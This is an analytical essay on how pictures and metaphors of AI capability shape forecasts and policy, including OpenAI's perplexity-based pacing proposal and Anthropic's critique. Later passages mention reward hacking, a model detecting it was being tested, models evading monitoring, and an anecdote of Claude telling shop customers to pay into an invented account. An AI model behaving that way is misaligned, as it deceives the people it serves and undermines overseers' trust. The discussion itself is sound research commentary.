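Averages over many experiments also show a small effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis* put the correlation between using a metaphor instead of literal language and attitude change at 0.07, so the choice explains about half a percent of the variation in attitudes. Across 91 experiments on political topics from 2000 to 2017, metaphors shifted people's views by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who read the metaphor would lean further in its direction than one who didn't about 53% of the time.

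That average includes metaphors of only a few words, which had an effect of 0.04. Metaphors that organised a whole account, such as reporting an election as a game with winners and losers, had an effect of 0.22, though only 0.11 when the topic was science or education. A drawing of AI as a star or a blob organises the whole subject, so it might affect judgments more than a passing phrase does. The effect was also larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and there was no clear effect on what people intended to do. All these experiments used text, so they are only indirect evidence about drawings.

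### Metaphors for AI systems

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a metaphor changes what people expect from an AI. Participants planned a holiday with a chatbot that was secretly a trained customer-support worker. Beforehand, they read that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, or they read no description. The workers didn't know which description each participant had seen.

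| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The metaphor changed people's predictions here, but only about how one chatbot would perform over the next few minutes. Its effect then reversed, because people who had expected little were pleasantly surprised. In a later experiment, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more eager to try a bot that sounded competent. The same metaphor can attract users at first and put them off later, so a company might choose a different one depending on whether it wants people to try its product or keep using it.

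Expectations don't always backfire like this. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people's judgments of a chatbot stayed close to their expectations. The results may differ because Khadpe and colleagues' participants were dealing with a competent human, whose good work was easy to recognise. It is also unclear how well a 2020 result applies to people who now use AI every day and already have their own expectations.

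In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied the metaphors people come up with themselves. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and sorted the 11,790 usable answers into 20 main groups. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Over that period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. Measures of how warm and how competent AI sounded rose by 41% and fell by 8% respectively, although the models were improving.

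These metaphors are mostly about what kind of thing AI is, and none of the 20 groups is about uneven abilities. One participant came close by comparing AI to an uncle who is right half the time. Blobs, stars and fortress walls seem to come from people who write about AI professionally, so most participants in an experiment on the general public would probably be seeing these pictures for the first time.

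People's metaphors for AI were related to their attitudes toward it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the metaphors and the impressions they conveyed raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the difference in trust, since someone who already thinks AI steals artists' work is likely to call it a thief.

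### Wording, warnings and predictions about work

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing Romero's claim, because it measured long-range predictions. The researchers edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. One described the systems in human terms, for example saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the models' mechanisms. Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants answered questions, including whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10–20 years.

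The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies and analysed 13 measures, including responsibility for harm, loss of control and the replacement of human workers. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of them and was inconclusive for the prediction about teachers. The articles about language models, taken alone, gave weak evidence that human-like wording changed this prediction, but one weak result among 13 measures could easily be chance.

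Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became much more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. But the combined measure of whether AI will replace human work barely changed, and the separate predictions about doctors and teachers were inconclusive. A text can therefore make people more worried about AI without clearly changing what they expect it to be capable of. The predictions about work may have barely changed because the articles were about catastrophes, not medicine or teaching. Hou and colleagues measured only how this group's answers changed after reading, and did not compare the change with that of the groups that read neutral articles. Still, the shift in opinion about AI's effect on society was too large to dismiss easily.

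The experiment tested human-like wording, which is only one kind of metaphor and doesn't give AI's abilities a shape. Participants also read the texts only once, and Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over months might have an effect that wouldn't show up in a single session.

### Straight lines and curves

Graphs affect predictions more directly than metaphors do, because people can extend a line by eye. They do this badly when growth is exponential. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponential series shown as numbers or graphs, and most answers were far too low.

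Suppose AI's time horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. It gained 13.5 hours in the last 3.6 months, so someone who extends that gain in a straight line will expect about 72 hours a year later. If the doubling continues, the horizon will reach about 272 hours. On a logarithmic axis the doublings form a straight line, so extending it with a ruler gives about 272 hours, but a line that is only 10% too steep gives 343. If the doublings slow down, the 72-hour forecast could turn out to be closer than the 272-hour one.

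A logarithmic axis also helps only if people understand it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers plotted the same data on both linear and logarithmic axes. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, found that people who saw deaths on a logarithmic axis understood the course of the pandemic less well and predicted it less accurately than people who saw a linear axis. The two groups also differed in their worries and policy preferences. But Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) found in a Canadian experiment that the axis had no effect on support for confinement.

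People who follow AI closely may be less prone to these mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Epoch AI roughly likens these forecasters to junior AI professionals, and their task of predicting the next year's benchmark scores differs from extending a steep curve by eye. Still, their record shows that people don't automatically underestimate AI progress.

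Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the time-horizon graph has won over experts too easily because it makes a story they already believed look rigorous. If so, the graph may have made them more confident without changing their predictions. This is a critic's opinion, and testing it would require asking experts for their forecasts and how sure they are, both before and after they see the graph.

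### What an experiment on pictures of AI would need

No published experiment seems to have shown people different drawings or graphs of AI capability and measured their forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that vary the question rather than a picture. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts give substantially different answers when a survey frames its questions differently. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public when AI would have subjective experience. Some people gave probabilities for fixed dates and others gave dates for fixed probabilities, but the median forecasts didn't differ significantly (p = 0.88).

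A proper experiment would give everyone the same information, such as the scores of one model and its predecessor on ten tasks. One group would see only a table, and others would see the scores as a single line, a blob over a circle, or two stars. The drawings would have to stop at the present. The last stage of Pueyo's blob is a forecast, because it shows AI covering everything people can do. Readers who agreed with it might just be believing what they were told, as the readers of the catastrophe articles may have done. A separate experiment could show the same time horizons on linear and logarithmic axes and ask readers to predict the horizon a year later, in hours.

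The researchers should measure each of the three effects separately:

- To find out what people notice, they could let participants choose what to look at next, such as the model's weakest tasks or its fastest improvements.
- To measure predictions, they should ask about named tasks and dates, so that they can later check whose forecasts were better. A drawing that changes forecasts might be making them more accurate.
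- To measure choices, they could ask how a hospital should divide its budget between AI and staff training. Some participants should make this choice without forecasting first, in case thinking about the future affects their answer.

The experiment would also need many participants. If drawings have the average effect of political metaphors, 0.11 standard deviations, each group needs about 1,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If they have the larger effect of metaphors that organise a whole account, about 320 per group would be enough. It would be worth adding a group that sees the same scores drawn in two ways. If the second drawing cancels the effect of the first, writers could avoid steering their readers by printing both.

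## How the pictures have fared as forecasts and entered decisions

Nobody has run that experiment, but people have made forecasts from these pictures since 1997, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to check. Several pictures have also appeared in arguments about what governments and AI companies should do. A picture guided a decision, rather than just illustrating it, if a different picture would have led to a different decision.

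### How long machines took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky and Bostrom described intelligence as a line along which AI passes from village idiot to genius in very little time. AI Impacts, a research project that collects historical evidence about AI, checked how long AI took to cover that range in several fields.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
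| Chess | Human beginner, 1957 at the latest | Better than any person, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Human beginner, before 1987 | Better than any person, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Human beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Chess has the most detailed record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76% at any level. A 1957 program was rated around 800, about the level of a human beginner. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match didn't prove it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person's rating before or since. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558.

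Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year afterwards. Bostrom was right that progress wouldn't stop at human level, but in chess the crossing took 49 years. The early ratings are rough because AI Impacts found no reliable source for them, but an error of a few hundred points wouldn't be enough to make the crossing quick.

The other figures depend more on where the human range begins and ends. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) starts the range with people who have barely learned the game. The range among people who have trained for years is narrower, and AlphaGo crossed much of it in a single step. For StarCraft, a strategy video game, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with programmers for its starting date. The figure for image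 recognition, the quick case, comes from AI Impacts (2020) and covers only the range between untrained and trained people.

Yudkowsky could reply that he was comparing brains, while the gap between a beginner and Kasparov comes largely from practice. That defends his claim about brains, but not the forecast people drew from it, that AI would overtake humans with almost no warning.

All four records also come from programs built for one task, and language models have crossed the range in mathematics much faster. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-4 got less than half marks for mathematics in 2023, and GPT-5 got full marks in 2025. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. This progress took less than four years, or about 70 if counted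 from the first theorem-proving programs of the 1950s, but a mathematician who first took notice of AI in 2023 had little more warning than Bostrom predicted.

### Aschenbrenner's graph after two years

Aschenbrenner made a more specific forecast in a 2024 graph. Its labels compare models with schoolchildren and then continue to "Automated AI Researcher/Engineer?", a level he thought models could plausibly reach by 2027.

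Toner objected that such labels hide unevenness, and gave examples from 2025. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude hesitated over an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up their price, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also told someone it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. In another project, Gemini complained about bugs in a web shop, but it was clicking in the wrong places. A smart high-schooler might fail at calculus but wouldn't make these mistakes.

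By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's latest models. But people still chose most research directions, and agents were far more reliable at some kinds of research task than others.

Aschenbrenner's date for the automated researcher still looks reasonable, with a year left. Toner was right that AI would automate research part by part. This is now happening, and a company that waited for a complete automated researcher would have missed the last year of change.

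The straight line also does not show a change of method. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Someone who had watched only the first stage would have thought that AI was not improving.

### The order in which skills fell

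Moravec's 1997 map of human abilities makes it seem less strange that a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis but not be trusted with a junior employee's paperwork. The map ranked theorem proving as much easier for computers than hand-eye coordination.

Hand-eye coordination is still hard for AI. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at how GPT-6 Astra did in October 2026 on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra was excellent at arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, which takes some knowledge but little dexterity. It struggled with precise movements such as putting tubes into a rack. It still had the highest average score for a while, ahead of specialised robot models, because enough of the tasks rewarded knowledge. Another model might have come first if the set had included a couple more precision tasks.

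Moravec's picture was less accurate about social interaction, which he also put on the peaks. Social interaction involves several skills that differ in how hard they are for AI, and AI acquired some of them before robots could handle test tubes. Toner said in October 2025 that AI was already very good at building a relationship with one person by text, but she thought it would take much longer to manage a video call full of people with different goals, or to earn a supplier's trust over years.

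Moravec didn't mark most modern office work on his map, so AI's low scores on long freelance projects are not evidence for or against the map. His deadline for AI to reach the peaks, about 2047, is also still far off.

Experts who have more recently judged how hard tasks are for AI have misjudged how soon it would manage them. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions written with leading mathematicians, on which the available models scored 2%. A month later o3 scored 25.2%. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, quotes Epoch AI's director as saying that this was far better than his team had expected so soon. The team was right that the questions were hard for the models of the day, but could infer little from that about how long they would stay hard.

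OpenAI had the same difficulty with its own models. Pachocki writes that it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear as the models got better at predicting text. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the graph each ability would fall. OpenAI can measure how well a model predicts text, but it learns how good that prediction must be for a given ability only when a model gains the ability.

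### The weak spots of December 2025

The star drawings were a year old in December 2026, long enough for a short but informative test of them as forecasts. One Useful Thing had listed AI's weaknesses at the time, including invented facts, poor memory, and trouble with simple visual puzzles, running a vending machine and reading medical images. Romero had argued that weaknesses like these would be hard to fix.

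Some of these weaknesses didn't last long. By late 2026 AI had largely mastered the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks. It had overcome its trouble with running a vending machine even sooner, at least in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, which simulates running a vending business over a long period. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, against a previous record of $5,478. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, thezvi quotes Andon Labs as saying that the best models no longer struggled to stay coherent over long periods, which the test was built to measure. Simulated suppliers are easier to deal with than real ones, though, and Mollick's own trial of an AI-run business in November stopped before the launch.

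Invented facts have become less of a problem too. Mollick wrote in November 2026 that AI's unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe. His new examples were about taste and judgment.

Memory is a partial case, because notes help a model within a job but don't give it the permanent learning from experience that Mollick said was missing. Opus 4.6 was the first model that Andon Labs had seen use its notes intelligently, by going back to check which suppliers had been good.

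His claim about medical images is harder to score, because it was that AI couldn't replace doctors until it read the images better. AI hasn't replaced doctors, but the law and the rest of a doctor's job could have prevented that even if AI read every scan perfectly. A fair test would compare AI with radiologists on new scans from ordinary hospitals.

The gaps that closed first were mostly in tasks that somebody had turned into a scored test, which fits Karpathy's theory about checkable tasks. Romero's forecast did badly on those tasks but has held up better for learning on the job and skilled manual work. Mollick's forecast of sudden jumps did well. His forecast that new gaps would keep appearing is also right so far, but such a forecast is very hard to get wrong unless the forecaster names the gaps in advance.

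| Picture | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single line (2008, 2015) | AI crosses the human range very quickly | Wrong for chess, Go and StarCraft; close for language models in maths |
| Aschenbrenner's graph (2024) | A steady climb to an automated AI researcher, plausibly by 2027 | On course, but some research skills are far ahead of others |
| Landscape (1997) | Theorem proving falls before hand-eye coordination and social interaction | Right about hands; conversation fell early |
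| Jagged frontier (2023) | The wall moves outwards and people misjudge where it is | Right on both counts |
| Blob (2025) | Every gap closes and AI covers all human abilities | Several gaps have closed; skilled physical work and many long projects remain |
| Star over a circle (2025) | The weak spots hardly improve | Wrong for puzzles and simulated shopkeeping; open for lasting memory |

The jagged frontier has the best record, partly because it predicted the least. It didn't specify the order in which AI would acquire skills or the final shape of its capabilities. Moravec and Aschenbrenner made predictions that could more easily have been wrong, so their partial successes are more useful to a forecaster.

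### Bombs and races

In another picture, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is like the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders could tell for certain whether it worked, and it changed the world at once. Someone who thinks of AGI this way will expect a clear moment of success, immediate effects and a lasting advantage for the country that gets there first. A crash programme to build it before anyone else then seems sensible.

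Critics of the comparison reject all three expectations. No test marks when AGI arrives. Some people thought OpenAI's o3 had reached it in 2025, and Mollick wrote in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 almost had, but neither claim required companies or governments to do anything in particular. Economic effects come later because businesses have to reorganise, which took decades with electricity. The knowledge spreads quickly between countries because hundreds of thousands of specialists have it and most of them work for private companies.

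The claim that AI progress has no finishing line has held up well. The expectation that change would take decades is less secure, since AI changed programming within a few years. The lack of a finishing line also doesn't make AI safe, because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whatever people call it.

People also picture the race between the United States and China as a single line, with two countries on it instead of a mouse and Einstein. Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how big that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian concludes that fear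 of losing affects American policy more than the measured gap does.

If that is right, the race picture is leading policymakers to choose policies that conflict with the data. But Qian's evidence comes from conversations and public statements, which show that the picture is popular among people who influence policy, but not that any particular rule would have been different without it.

The word "jagged" has also entered policy writing, including the 2026 editions of Stanford University's AI Index and of the International AI Safety Report, a review written for governments. Toner's talk gives examples of the advice people draw from the idea, though she calls these implications tentative. She expects organisations that can change how they work to have an advantage, and wants people who follow AI closely to argue more with people who have built military equipment or run laboratories. She also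 thinks lasting unevenness would be good news for AI control, in which people use other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model they don't trust. Most of these implications would also appeal to someone who only thought that companies adopt new technology slowly, so the picture of a jagged frontier may not have been necessary to reach them.

### A speed limit based on one number

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a single number to help decide how fast AI should advance. The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. A model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

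L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. Researchers measure L after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and before reinforcement learning.

OpenAI measures L mainly on its own internal code. The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token, assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice.

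| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports at that level | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) | 37% |
| 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) | 40% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Not yet reached by a released model; new abilities expected, of an unknown kind | About 50% |

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and argued for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Altman described this as a high-level idea whose details would matter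 a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

One of those details is the human baseline. The principle is about the distance between AI and people, but OpenAI's graph doesn't include human performance. It shows that one model predicts code better than another, and it would take a different measurement to tell how far either is above or below a person.

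Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own, and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind his main objection, which compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

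| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from about 130 to 133 to 140.

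Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a cap in unhelpful ways. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, explains that a developer could make its loss look worse through technical choices in pretraining without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. The developer could get a worse score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

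A cap on pretraining might also push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can train a model to pursue high reward instead of the intended goal. Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He treats this as preliminary because Fable was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

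The example of GPT-4.5 shows that a limit based only on loss would fail, but OpenAI didn't propose one. Pachocki had already listed perplexity's weaknesses, including that it ignores later training and that it's hard to compare across companies that test on different data. The argument about incentives is a stronger objection, because even with other evaluations added, companies would still be tempted to shift effort into reinforcement learning unless those evaluations could also stop a model.

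Another problem is judging how large a step is. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. If it is 0.6 on OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes 13%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible loss, so a limit that looks cautious on the graph could allow a very large jump. In an analysis described by 机器之心, METR also found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in the capability index.

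Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants people to track the share of work on new models that AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Equal steps on the index need not mean equal gains in capability, but the other measures suit an AI with uneven abilities better than any overall score does, because a model could be mediocre on average and still be very good at evading monitoring.

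### Where a picture changed the outcome

Two American laws provide the clearest case of a picture guiding a decision. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the most advanced models partly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold uses computation to place models on a single scale of capability, and it affects which models and developers have legal duties. With a lower threshold, or a test of particular abilities, the laws would cover a different set of models and developers.

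The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has already become a worse measure of capability. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer operations than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better methods had made up for the smaller amount of computation. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more models for now but could become outdated in the same way.

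The only decision perplexity has guided so far is OpenAI's choice to publish a figure it used to keep secret. It hasn't yet led anyone to stop a model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief doubts whether companies' scores are comparable.

Both companies had slowed down without any such limit. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic announced in late November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company attributed its pause to a score reaching a threshold. The graphs they published afterwards help explain the worries behind those decisions.

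Altman's comparison with dogs is also an illustration. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying that he doesn't want to be a Labrador, meaning a creature that someone cleverer looks after and makes decisions for. Like Urban's staircase, the comparison is a vivid reason to want limits, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 0.70 and 0.68.
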